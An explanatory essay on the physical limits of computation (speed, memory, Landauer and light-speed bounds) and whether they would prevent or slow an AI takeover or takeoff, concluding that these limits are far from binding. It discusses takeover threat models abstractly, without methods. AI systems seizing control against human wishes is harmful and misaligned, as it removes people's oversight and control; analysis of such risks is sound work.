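# Physical limits of computation and what an AI takeover would require

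## Physical limits, takeover stories and what it means for a limit to bind

The physical limits of computation are bounds on how fast a given amount of matter and energy can compute, how much information it can hold and how little energy a computation can use. They follow from quantum mechanics, thermodynamics and relativity, and they apply to every computer, including one that runs an artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that AI systems will become capable enough to take control of the world against human wishes. Do the physical limits rule out such a takeover, or at least a quick one?

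Four limits matter for the question. The speed limit, associated with Bremermann and with Margolus and Levitin, caps how many elementary steps per second a system can carry out with a given amount of energy. The memory limit, or Bekenstein bound, caps how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit of information. The speed of light caps how fast one part of a computer can signal to another. At the clock rate of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, light travels only 16 centimetres between ticks (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*).

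*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, lists all four among the reasons why even a superintelligent AI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It also acknowledges that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a specific feat, such as "curing" ageing or simulating a full human brain, is possible. Drawing a conclusion about AI from a physics formula takes several steps, and most mistakes are in the units.

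### Why start from physics

Forecasts of AI usually rely on history. Genewein and colleagues compare the arrival of cheap machine thinking to mechanical industrialisation, and they mention the rival view that AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. These comparisons lead to very different expectations, and it is hard to see how the historical record could settle which one fits. Extrapolating trends also has a poor record. Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that the semiconductor industry's roadmap once forecast 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

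A limit derived from physics avoids this problem, because someone can accept it while doubting that the steam engine is any guide to AI. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), calls Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and expects it to break down at some point. He derives his own bounds from a few constants, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, so they don't depend on guesses about future technology. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, makes the same point about intelligent beings in general: physics constrains them "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, writes that once a machine had reached the limits, no amount of ingenuity could produce a faster one.

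*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets aside human constraints such as regulation and concentrates on physical ones, "as these are easier to analyse". That is a fair reason to begin with physics, but it isn't evidence that the physical constraints are the ones that will matter. Sandberg opens his discussion of speed with a remark by Rolf Landauer, the physicist behind the heat limit, that "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins". Landauer meant that anyone can write a formula linking energy and time on a napkin and persuade a lunch companion that it limits computers.

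### Bits, operations, FLOP and erasures

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as applying a logic gate to one or two bits. The NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. Lloyd notes that these two gates, plus one that copies a bit, are enough to build any logical function.

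People who build AI or forecast its progress measure computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores roughly in scientific notation, as a set of digits times a power of a fixed base. Despite the name, one FLOP takes many operations in the sense used here.

Erasing a bit means losing its value, for example when a circuit resets it to 0 whatever it was before. Lloyd explains that the laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in the bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit of the computer, the machine has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it is lost for practical purposes, and entropy rises.

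The speed limit applies to operations and the Landauer limit to erasures, while AI forecasts are given in FLOP. There is no fixed number of operations or erasures per FLOP to use when comparing them.

To relate operations to FLOP, Ho and colleagues use a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers as the simplest stand-in for a FLOP. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders (an adder is itself a small cluster of gates), or about 64 gates in total and, on their count, some 300 to 370 transistors. If the size of the circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does for schoolbook multiplication, a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. Real chips use far more. Multiplying the H100's 80 billion transistors by its clock rate of 1.83 billion cycles per second, then dividing by its stated output of 16-bit FLOP per second, gives roughly 148,000 transistors per FLOP.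 Some of that circuitry serves other purposes, but even after allowing for this, Ho and colleagues find that the chip uses about ten times more transistors than the multiplier alone would need.

A careless conversion can therefore give a badly wrong estimate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that commissioned a long study of how much computing power would match the human brain, gives an example using an older Nvidia chip, the V100. An investigator who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP for every transistor in every clock cycle, which would give an estimate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

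The number of operations does not determine the number of bits erased either. A NOT gate erases nothing, because its output reveals its input. An AND gate's output of 1 means that both inputs were 1, but an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, so the computer loses information unless it has kept the inputs elsewhere. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) uses this example and puts the loss in ordinary processors at up to one bit per gate in each clock cycle. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle perform any number of operations without erasing a bit.

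Davidson and colleagues estimate that each FLOP at 8-bit precision erases roughly 10 bits. The calculation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits, plus a few in intermediate steps. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a 2023 paper, gives a range. For numbers of N bits, an ideal design loses about N bits per calculation and a more realistic one about N log N. With logarithms to base 2, that is between 8 and 24 erasures at 8-bit precision and between 16 and 64 at 16-bit. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, which Davidson and colleagues convert into 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. With 24 erasures per FLOP instead of 10, the same limit would allow less than half as many FLOP per joule.

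FLOP counts also leave out memory and communication. A processor sits idle if it cannot store the numbers it needs or fetch them in time, however fast its arithmetic is. Open Philanthropy's study assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and warns that its FLOP figures alone therefore cannot show that a particular machine could match a brain.

### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

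Numbers in this subject differ so much in size that writers compare them by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^19 is five orders of magnitude above 10^14. The disputed estimates of 10 and 24 erasures per FLOP differ by less than half an order of magnitude, which is worth arguing about if a limit is one order of magnitude away, but not if it is twenty.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from a third of the FLOP, every existing chip does the work of three. Genewein and colleagues estimate the recent growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors. Each year, computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude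 a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that other published estimates are higher.

The four physical limits apply to the hardware and to how much of it a given supply of energy and matter can support. They do not cap the factor of 3. Mathematics puts some limits on algorithms, but nobody can calculate from Planck's constant how few FLOP it takes to learn chemistry. Davidson and colleagues estimate how far software could still improve, and they use the term "effective physical limits" there too. But they get the estimate by comparing the training of AI models with the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning, and then guessing how much better than a brain an algorithm could be. The guess may be reasonable, but it is not a law of physics, and an argument that combines it with the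 Landauer limit is only as firm as the guess.

### Takeover and takeoff

Discussions often conflate two things that physics might prevent, takeover and takeoff. A takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over the world's affairs against human wishes. A takeoff is a period in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises much faster than before. Either could happen without the other, since people might stay in charge throughout a takeoff, and AI systems might gain control after decades of slow progress.

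Takeover stories can also need very different amounts of compute, because what a takeover needs depends on the opposition and the method. The AI systems have to outdo people at whatever decides the contest, which might be only a few things. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that supplements the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contends that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. It cites groups of humans who gained a lot from fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. The appeal to physics was meant to avoid this kind of historical comparison, and the page gives no figure in FLOP, which would be needed to compare its claim with a physical limit. Other stories require more capable AI. The superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe would outperform tens of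 thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

The resources a takeoff needs depend on how far it goes. If better algorithms drive it, it can begin on existing chips. If it also requires more and better chips, each tenfold increase in physical compute brings it one order of magnitude closer to the physical limits. In some models, the growth rate rises with capability, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. A finite amount of matter can't support infinite growth, so physics would certainly stop such a takeoff at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth well before then. But a takeover might need only the early part of that growth, so the certainty of an eventual limit doesn't rule one out.

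### Ceilings, requirements and margins

Four terms make the comparison exact. A ceiling is the most computation, memory or efficiency that a physical law allows for given resources. The last three words matter, because a kilogram of matter, a data centre and a planet have different ceilings under the same law. A requirement is the compute, power or speed that a particular takeover or takeoff story needs in order to happen. The margin is the number of orders of magnitude between them:

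margin = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ requirement)

A limit binds a takeover story when the story requires more than the limit allows, which makes the margin negative. If a story requires 10^20 FLOP per second and physics allows 10^30, the margin is ten orders of magnitude, so the limit does not bind.

A speed limit of 300 km/h does not bind a car that can only do 150. Even if the police enforce it strictly, it makes no difference to the journey. If the driver is late, the cause is the engine, the traffic or the fuel. If the car is given an engine that can do 350, the same limit begins to bind. Whether a limit binds therefore always depends on the particular thing somebody wants to do.

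A negative margin rules out a story, given the resources it assumes, but a story with a positive margin may still fail because of some other obstacle. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the limits he derives. Markov calls a limit loose when it is too far from practice to obstruct anything, and tight when real machines run up against it. He judges the bounds based on the work of Bremermann and Bekenstein "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". Taken alone, they would allow Moore's law to continue for more than a century, whereas the chip industry in 2014 expected it to last another 10 to 20 years, for technological and economic reasons.

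How much compute a task requires is harder to establish than how much physics allows. Open Philanthropy's study concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The study does not claim that this is the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough and physics allows more, the physical limit does not bind. A limit below that figure might not bind either, since a more efficient method could need less. To show that a limit binds, someone would have to establish the least compute that could do the task, which is very hard for anything as loosely specified as taking over the world.

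A limit can also depend on an assumption that turns out to be unnecessary. Markov's example comes from chip-making, where lasers print circuits through a patterned mask. A standard optics formula implied that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not produce 65-nanometre features, yet manufacturers went on to use it for the 45- to 22-nanometre chip generations. The optics was sound, but engineers had assumed that the mask must look like the pattern it prints. By distorting the mask, they could get a sharp pattern from a blurred image. The Landauer limit is also conditional. It sets a minimum energy for erasing bits but none for computing without erasing them, so a takeover story that seems to break the limit may only require a different kind of computer.

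## Limits on speed: Bremermann's limit and the Margolus–Levitin theorem

The speed limit applies to reversible computers too, because it doesn't depend on whether a machine erases anything. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed one version in 1962, relying partly on guesswork. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a more exact version in 1998.

### Bremermann's argument

Bremermann (1962) conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* that no data-processing system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including its power supply. Processing a bit here means sending it along a channel inside the machine, such as the connection between the memory and the arithmetic unit.

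A machine must represent information physically, for example by a hole in a paper tape. Bremermann supposed that the machine represents it by amounts of energy. If the machine can measure energy only to within ΔE, it can divide a total of E_max into at most E_max/ΔE distinguishable portions. It can represent the most information by giving each portion its own store, which represents one bit by either holding the portion or being empty. A single store with n levels would represent only log₂ n bits.

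Two laws of physics then supply the numbers. By Einstein's equation, a machine of mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light, so E_max cannot be larger than that. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in the form Bremermann used, the imprecision of an energy measurement multiplied by its duration Δt is at least Planck's constant h, or 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A measurement that lasts Δt therefore cannot separate energies closer together than h/Δt, and the number of bits the machine can read in that time is at most

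mc² ÷ (h/Δt) = (mc²/h) × Δt

The maximum rate is mc²/h. For one kilogram, mc² is 9 × 10^16 joules, and dividing by h gives about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. Bremermann's figure is a little higher because he rounded up twice.

Bremermann returned to the subject at a symposium in 1965. *Quantum noise and information* (1967), the printed version of his talk, starts from signals rather than stored information. A signal of frequency ν carries its energy in quanta of size hν. No quantum inside a closed system can have more energy than the system's whole mass supplies, mc², so the frequency cannot exceed mc²/h. Converting this frequency to bits per second also requires knowing how much noise the signal must overcome.

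Mass-energy equivalence and the size of a quantum are standard physics, but the steps that connect them to computing are heuristic. In 1962 Bremermann called his result a conjecture because the argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem". The weakest step is the use of the uncertainty principle. Time is not a measurable property of a particle in the way that position is, and it was unclear what an uncertainty relation between energy and time meant. Bremermann also assumed that reading any signal amounts to measuring an energy, but gave no argument beyond "it seems". His result agreed with Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel only if signal and noise were equally strong and the noise came from quantum fluctuations, since he had left out heat.

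Bremermann nevertheless thought his figure was generous, because part of the machine's mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and a digital computer needs spare capacity to correct errors. He valued the bound because it did not depend on the machine's design.

Bremermann's formula omits the machine's size. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, notes that it would let a processor with the mass of the Earth handle each bit in 10^-75 seconds, far less than the Planck time of about 10^-43 seconds, below which present theories of physics stop working. If the steps have to follow one another, each takes at least as long as light needs to cross the processor. A processor of mass M cannot be smaller than about GM/c² (G is the gravitational constant) without collapsing into a black hole. Adding mass therefore shortens Bremermann's minimum time, h/Mc², but lengthens the minimum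 crossing time, GM/c³. The two are equal at √(Gh/c⁵), which is the Planck time, so a serial processor of any mass can handle at most about 10^43 bits per second.

Ordinary matter has a much lower serial limit. W. W. Bledsoe, whom Bremermann told of his conjecture in 1960, combined it with the speed of light and a maximum density of 20 grams per cubic centimetre. He calculated that fetching something from memory takes at least 10^-20 seconds. A serial machine could therefore do at most about 10^20 fetches per second, whereas an H100 chip runs at about 2 × 10^9 clock cycles per second. Neither serial limit caps a machine's total output, because a large machine can do many things in parallel. The limits matter for scenarios in which an AI completes one long chain of reasoning very fast, but even Bledsoe's is about 50 billion times the H100's clock rate.

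### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin (1998) asked how soon a system can reach a state that is perfectly distinguishable from its starting state, without framing the question in terms of bits or measurements. Quantum states can be partly alike, and their overlap is a number between 0 and 1 whose square is the probability that a system in one state would pass a test for the other. When the overlap is 0, a suitable measurement can always tell the two apart, and physicists call the states orthogonal.

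Let E be the system's mean energy above its ground state, which is the state of lowest energy. The theorem states that the time t to reach an orthogonal state satisfies

t ≥ h/4E

so the system can make at most 4E/h such changes per second.

The proof begins by writing any quantum state as a combination of states with definite energies E₁, E₂, …, whose weights p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. Each component behaves like a clock hand that turns through an angle x = 2πEₙt/h in time t, so components with higher energy turn faster. The overlap with the starting state is the length of the weighted average of all the hands. At the start, the hands all point the same way and the overlap is 1. It reaches 0 when the hands cancel, so that the weighted averages of cos x and sin x are both zero.

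Margolus and Levitin then use an inequality that holds for every x from 0 upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Averaging both sides over the components replaces x by 2πEt/h, where E is now the mean energy:

average of cos x ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π)(average of sin x)

When the states are orthogonal, both averages are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and so t ≥ h/4E. The proof applies to any isolated system whose governing laws do not change with time, regardless of what the system is made of or how it works.

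An equal superposition of the ground state, at energy zero, and a state of energy 2E has mean energy E and reaches the Margolus–Levitin limit exactly. The phase of the ground-state component stays fixed while the phase of the other makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, at t = h/(4E), the two components' contributions to the overlap with the initial state cancel, so the system has reached an orthogonal state.

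This example also shows why the new limit is four times Bremermann's. With E equal to mc², the theorem allows 4mc²/h changes per second, or 5.4 × 10^50 for a kilogram. One factor of two arises because Bremermann treated E as the maximum energy, which caps the frequency at E/h, while a system whose mean energy is E can include components at 2E, with a frequency of 2E/h. The other arises because the system reaches an orthogonal state after half a turn, whereas the relation ΔE Δt ≥ h in effect requires a full turn.

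The full factor of four applies only to a system that alternates between two states, too few for a useful computer. For a cycle of N orthogonal states, Margolus and Levitin show that each step takes at least (N − 1)/N × h/2E. This equals h/4E for two states and approaches h/2E as the sequence grows, so a long computation can pass through at most about 2E/h distinct states per second. They also show how to construct a state of an ordinary large system that very nearly achieves this rate. If the system's maximum energy is known instead of its mean, the limit for long sequences is E_max/h, which is Bremermann's formula with a sounder derivation.

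Splitting the machine into parts that run in parallel doesn't raise the total maximum rate, because each part's maximum rate is proportional to its share of the energy, and the shares add up to E.

### Mean energy and the spread of energy

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had already proved another limit in 1945. It has the same form,

t ≥ h/4ΔE

but ΔE here is the standard deviation of the energy, a measure of how widely the state is spread over different energies. A system with exactly one energy has no spread and never reaches a different state, however much energy it contains. In the picture of the clock hands, change comes from hands that turn at different rates, and with one energy there is only one rate.

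Each of the two limits can be useless where the other is strict. Margolus and Levitin describe a state that has most of its weight on two low energies and a little on two very high ones. If the high pair is moved further up and its weight is reduced to keep the mean fixed, the spread grows without limit. The Mandelstam–Tamm minimum time then shrinks towards zero, even though the state does not change any faster. Before 1998 it was therefore unclear whether a fixed mean energy limited speed at all. Conversely, a system with a high mean energy and a narrow spread has to change slowly, although h/4E would permit a much faster change.

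Both limits always hold, so the longer of the two minimum times is the one that counts:

t ≥ the larger of h/4E and h/4ΔE

Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, call this the unified bound and ask whether any system can reach it, as some earlier writers had assumed without proof. Levitin and Toffoli show that only the half-and-half state described above does, apart from trivial variations, and in that state ΔE equals E. For any other ratio of spread to mean, no state reaches the bound exactly, but some come arbitrarily close. The mean and spread alone therefore can't give a tighter bound.

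Mathematicians and physicists are still refining the theorem. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that attains the limit, including the version for incomplete changes of state. It shows that "faithful" states, in which every possibility has a nonzero probability, never attain it. These include the state of any system in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero.

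### Tests on atoms and superconducting chips

Early experiments used systems that effectively had only two energy levels. In the simplest such case, both limits give the same minimum time, so these experiments could not distinguish between them. In *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021) used an atom held in a trap of laser light, which has many energy levels and can also escape. They used a laser pulse to put the atom into a superposition of two internal states. In one state, the trap was effectively shifted sideways, so the atom began to move toward the trap's new center. In the other, the atom stayed where it was and provided a reference for its original state. A second pulse recombined the two, and the strength of the resulting interference pattern gave the overlap between the moving atom's state and its original state.

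Ness and colleagues used the same measurements to find the mean energy, from how the pattern shifted at early times, and the energy spread, from how it faded. The pulses could be as short as 45 nanoseconds, while the motion took microseconds. They repeated the experiment for 34 combinations of trap displacement and starting state, averaging over about 20 atoms at a time. Every data point fell within the range the unified bound permits. In most of the 34 cases, only the Mandelstam–Tamm limit constrained the motion, but in a few, all with small displacements, the Margolus–Levitin limit became the constraining one at later times.

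Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum highway*, controlled which limit was the strictest for a single qubit in a superconducting quantum processor. A qubit, the processor's basic element, is a two-level system that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. They changed the strength of the microwaves driving the qubit while keeping its starting state the same. In one setting the qubit reached an orthogonal state after about 40 nanoseconds, exactly at the bound. In the others it turned back before reaching one.

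Zhu and colleagues then repeated the test on a three-level system, a chain of six qubits and a grid of nine. In the chain, raising one energy parameter moved the system from the Mandelstam–Tamm regime to the Margolus–Levitin one. They also examined a third limit, which applies when a system has a maximum energy. It uses how far the mean energy is below that maximum instead of how far it is above the ground state. A qubit almost at the top of its energy range is therefore as slow as one almost at the bottom.

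These experiments are weaker evidence than a test of a new physical law would be, because the limits follow mathematically from quantum mechanics. A violation would have meant that quantum mechanics was wrong or, more likely, that the apparatus was faulty. The experiments are more useful for showing how close real systems come to the limits. A two-level system can match the bound, and the many-level atoms of Ness and colleagues stayed fairly near it. An atom that an experimenter moves may be much slower than the bound allows. *Demonstration of quantum brachistochrones between distant states of an atom* (2020) reports such transport at the fastest speed that preserves the atom's quantum state (a brachistochrone is a path of least time). Over long distances, the Mandelstam–Tamm formula gives a minimum time far shorter than the transport needs.

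### What a single joule allows

The figure of 10^50 per kilogram counts all of a computer's mc², nearly all of which is locked up in the mass of its atoms. A machine that converted its atoms into usable energy would be closer to a bomb. Michael Frank's paper *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* therefore treats Lloyd's imagined one-kilogram computer, which devotes all its rest mass to the computation, as a hypothetical limiting case.

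The theorem can accommodate the objection. E is the energy above the lowest state the system can reach, and Margolus and Levitin note that if the system can't have energies below a certain level, E should be measured from that level. For a computer whose atoms stay intact, E therefore excludes the atoms' rest energy.

Suppose that only one joule is left, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. Then

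4E/h = 4 ÷ (6.63 × 10^-34) ≈ 6 × 10^33 changes per second

For a long computation the rate is half that, so Margolus and Levitin write that adding one joule to a computer can never speed it up by more than about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. This limit is about 17 orders of magnitude lower than the limit for the full rest-mass energy of a kilogram, a reduction that would make almost any other estimate useless.

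An H100 shows how far current chips are from the limit. Multiplying its transistors by its clock rate gives about 1.5 × 10^20 transistor-cycles per second. If each of these were a separate change of state, the chip would need to contain only 5 × 10^-14 joules of usable energy to satisfy the theorem. One joule would be enough for 20 trillion such chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second, which is also Open Philanthropy's figure for a human brain, so one brain-equivalent on today's circuitry is about 13 orders of magnitude below the one-joule ceiling.

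The joule in this calculation is energy that the machine contains, and the theorem does not require the machine to use it up. In principle, an isolated computer could keep changing state indefinitely with the same joule. A data centre, by contrast, draws electricity continuously and turns almost all of it into heat. The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets no minimum for this heat.

### Whether a change of state is a step of computation

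The theorem limits computing speed only on the assumption that each elementary operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Levitin and Toffoli defend this assumption by arguing that only orthogonal states can be distinguished unambiguously. The assumption fits ordinary computers well, since flipping a bit from 0 to 1 puts it in an orthogonal state.

Counting state changes can overstate how much a system computes, because matter changes state all the time without computing anything of interest. Margolus and Levitin give the example of an atom at rest with a definite energy. Its state never changes, but an observer moving past sees it in a series of different places, each a distinct state. They exclude such changes by counting only in the system's own frame of reference, but the remaining changes are not necessarily useful to a programmer.

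Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, challenges the assumption by describing a quantum computer that can carry out any number of logic gates while passing through only a few orthogonal states. If that is possible, a limit on state changes per second does not limit gates per second.

Jordan's construction adapts an idea of Richard Feynman's. The computer has one set of qubits for data and another for a clock. Jordan arranges the interactions between them so that each time the clock advances one position, the data qubits undergo the next gate in the program. The clock's state then behaves like a particle travelling along a line, with one point for each gate.

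Jordan starts the clock in a wave packet, a quantum state spread over many positions at once, whereas a normal clock would be at one position at a time and each tick would take it to an orthogonal state. For a program of G gates, the packet is about G positions wide. To keep the computation from starting with some gates already done, he pads the program with steps that do nothing, before and after the real gates. The packet starts in the first stretch of padding, travels through the program and ends mostly in the second.

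Moving such a wide packet by one position hardly changes it, so consecutive states overlap almost completely. The packet has to travel about its own width to reach an orthogonal state. In the simplest picture, it passes through three orthogonal states, one before the program, one in the middle and one after, regardless of the number of gates. In an example that accounts for the packet's spreading, Jordan finds that a final measurement yields a completed computation with a probability of at least 88 per cent.

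The gates stay in order even though the time at which any one of them happens is very uncertain. Their timings are correlated, so a late gate delays all those after it by the same amount. Jordan also shows that the construction needs interactions between no more than four qubits at a time, and that these qubits can be close together on a flat surface.

The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, and Jordan's packet obeys it at every moment. (He quotes it with h/2E in place of h/4E, but the factor of two doesn't affect his argument, which concerns how speed grows with G.) He refutes the idea that the theorem implies a maximum rate of computation for a given energy. In his construction, the ratio of gates per second to energy grows in proportion to G, without limit. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts this and agrees that a realistic bound also needs assumptions about how densely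 a machine can pack information and how fast it can send it.

With interactions of fixed strength, the ratio of speed to energy in Jordan's machine grows without limit because its energy falls, while its speed stays constant at best. Making the machine run ever faster at constant energy would require stronger interactions as the program gets longer, and Jordan leaves open whether any design can avoid this. The basic version also needs about one extra clock qubit for every gate. More seriously, when he wrote, nobody had shown that a computer working at such low energies could correct errors from noise and imperfect parts.

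Jordan himself doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, and suggests deriving a limit from the distance between qubits instead. A signal must pass between two qubits for them to interact, so a gate takes at least the distance between them divided by the speed of light. At a spacing of a tenth of a nanometre, about the size of an atom, that is 3 × 10^-19 seconds. A gate between qubits on opposite sides of a large machine takes much longer. The total rate then depends on how many qubits fit into a given volume, and hence on the limits to memory.

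Jordan shows that energy alone may permit more computation than the Margolus–Levitin theorem suggests, so his correction doesn't support the hope that the speed limit will rule out a dangerous AI. A critic who wanted to lower the limit would have to argue that most state changes are useless for computing. To bring the limit for a single joule down to the speed of an H100, only about one state change in 20 trillion could be useful, even if every transistor in the chip is counted as making a separate change in every clock cycle.

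## Limits on memory and Lloyd's ultimate laptop

A fast machine with very little memory can't do much, so the limits of computation depend on storage as well as speed. The most general limit on storage is the Bekenstein bound, which applies to any object of known size and energy. In 2000, Lloyd combined limits on speed and memory to work out what one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could do as a computer. He called this imaginary machine the ultimate laptop.

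### The Bekenstein bound

An object stores information by being in one of several distinguishable states. An object with N such states stores log₂ N bits, so a row of m switches, which has 2^m settings, stores m bits. Physicists measure the number of states by the entropy S = k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. An object whose maximum entropy is S can therefore store S/(k ln 2) bits, so a limit on entropy is also a limit on memory.

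The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit of this kind in 1981, in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*:

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

In bits, the limit is 2πRE/(ħc ln 2), where R is the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses the object and E is the object's total energy, including the mc² of its mass. ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. The limit does not depend on what the object is made of. At a fixed energy, doubling the radius only doubles the limit, even though the sphere has eight times the volume.

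A sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, and one kilogram has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is

2π × 0.062 × (9.0 × 10^16) ÷ (3.16 × 10^-26 × 0.693) ≈ 1.6 × 10^42 bits

Bekenstein's later paper *Black holes and information theory* puts the limit for a compact disc at about 10^40 bits, which it describes as many orders of magnitude above any foreseeable capacity. The holographic bound, which depends only on the area of the surface around an object, is 28 orders of magnitude looser for the disc.

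### The argument from black holes

One limit on computer memory came from the study of black holes. *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Bousso, 2018) traces the connection to a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics, which states that total entropy never decreases. If someone throws a box of gas into a black hole, the entropy of the gas disappears from view. In 1972 Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has entropy proportional to the area of its horizon (the surface beyond which nothing can return). The horizon grows when the black hole swallows the box, and the resulting increase in the black hole's entropy should make up for the entropy lost with the gas.

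But the horizon grows according to the energy that falls in, so an experimenter could try to throw in a lot of entropy with very little energy. Bousso describes doing this by slowly lowering the box towards the black hole on a string. The box does work as it descends, like a weight on a pulley, so it has less energy left to add to the black hole. If its centre could reach the horizon, it would add no energy, and its entropy would vanish without the horizon growing to compensate.

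The size of the box prevents this. If the box has radius R, its lower side touches the horizon when its centre is still a distance R away, and the experimenter can extract no more work. Dropping the box from there enlarges the horizon by an area of 8πGRE/c⁴, where G is the gravitational constant. A black hole's entropy is kc³/4Għ times its horizon area, so the entropy rises by 2πkRE/ħc. For the second law to hold, the box cannot have contained more entropy than this, which is the Bekenstein bound. The mass of the black hole and the constant G both cancel out, so the bound depends only on the box's radius and energy and applies even when there is no black hole nearby.

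*Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics* reaches a similar limit with a simpler argument. The object falls into the black hole, which then radiates until it returns to its original mass. The black hole's entropy also returns to its original value, so the radiation must carry at least as much entropy as the object had. This argument uses only the ordinary second law and known properties of the radiation.

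Physicists argued about the bound through the 1980s and 1990s. William Unruh and Robert Wald contended that known quantum effects near the horizon already preserve the second law, which would make the bound unnecessary. Others looked for counterexamples. Quantum theory allows the space inside certain cavities to have negative energy, and the formula then gives a negative limit. If nature had a huge number of particle species, an object could hold more information without more energy, because the particular species it contained would also encode information.

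Bekenstein replied to several such cases in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* He restricted the bound to complete systems whose own gravity is weak. A complete system includes the walls of the cavity, whose mass far outweighs the negative energy inside. Bousso objects that counting the walls makes the bound nearly trivial, since hardly any real system then comes close to it. The usual answer to the objection based on the number of particle species was that nature has only a few light ones, which is true but makes the bound depend on an accident.

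### Casini's proof

Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined S, E and R precisely. In quantum field theory, particles have no sharp edges, and even empty space has fluctuations. The fluctuations inside any region are correlated with those just outside, so the region has entropy for an observer who can see only the inside. This entropy is infinite when calculated in full, whether or not the region contains anything.

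Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, built on work by Donald Marolf and others and defined ΔS as the entropy of the region with the object in it minus the entropy of the same region when empty. On the other side of the inequality, he replaced the product of R and E with ΔK, which adds up the energy in the region, giving more weight to energy further from the boundary, and subtracts the contribution of empty space. For a compact object at a distance R from a flat boundary, ΔK is about 2πRE/ħc.

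The proof then uses relative entropy, which measures how well an observer could tell two states apart. Casini showed that the relative entropy of the occupied region and the empty one equals ΔK − ΔS (with entropy in units of k). Relative entropy is never negative, so ΔS cannot exceed ΔK. The species problem also disappears, because extra species increase the entropy of the empty region too, and the difference between the two entropies levels off before it can exceed the bound.

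*Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the physics behind the Bekenstein bound is just quantum mechanics and special relativity, so black holes are not essential to it. Casini suggests that the bound adds no new physical constraint once quantum effects are included, which is close to what Unruh and Wald had argued. *Comment on the Bekenstein bound* (2018) derives the bound by a different mathematical method.

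Some disagreement remains about the right formulation of the bound. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes Casini's version as widely accepted but not the only viable one, and notes that it does not fully capture Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by size and energy. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) adds that both sides of Casini's inequality can be negative, which is awkward for a measure of storage, though he and a colleague later found a version that avoids this problem.

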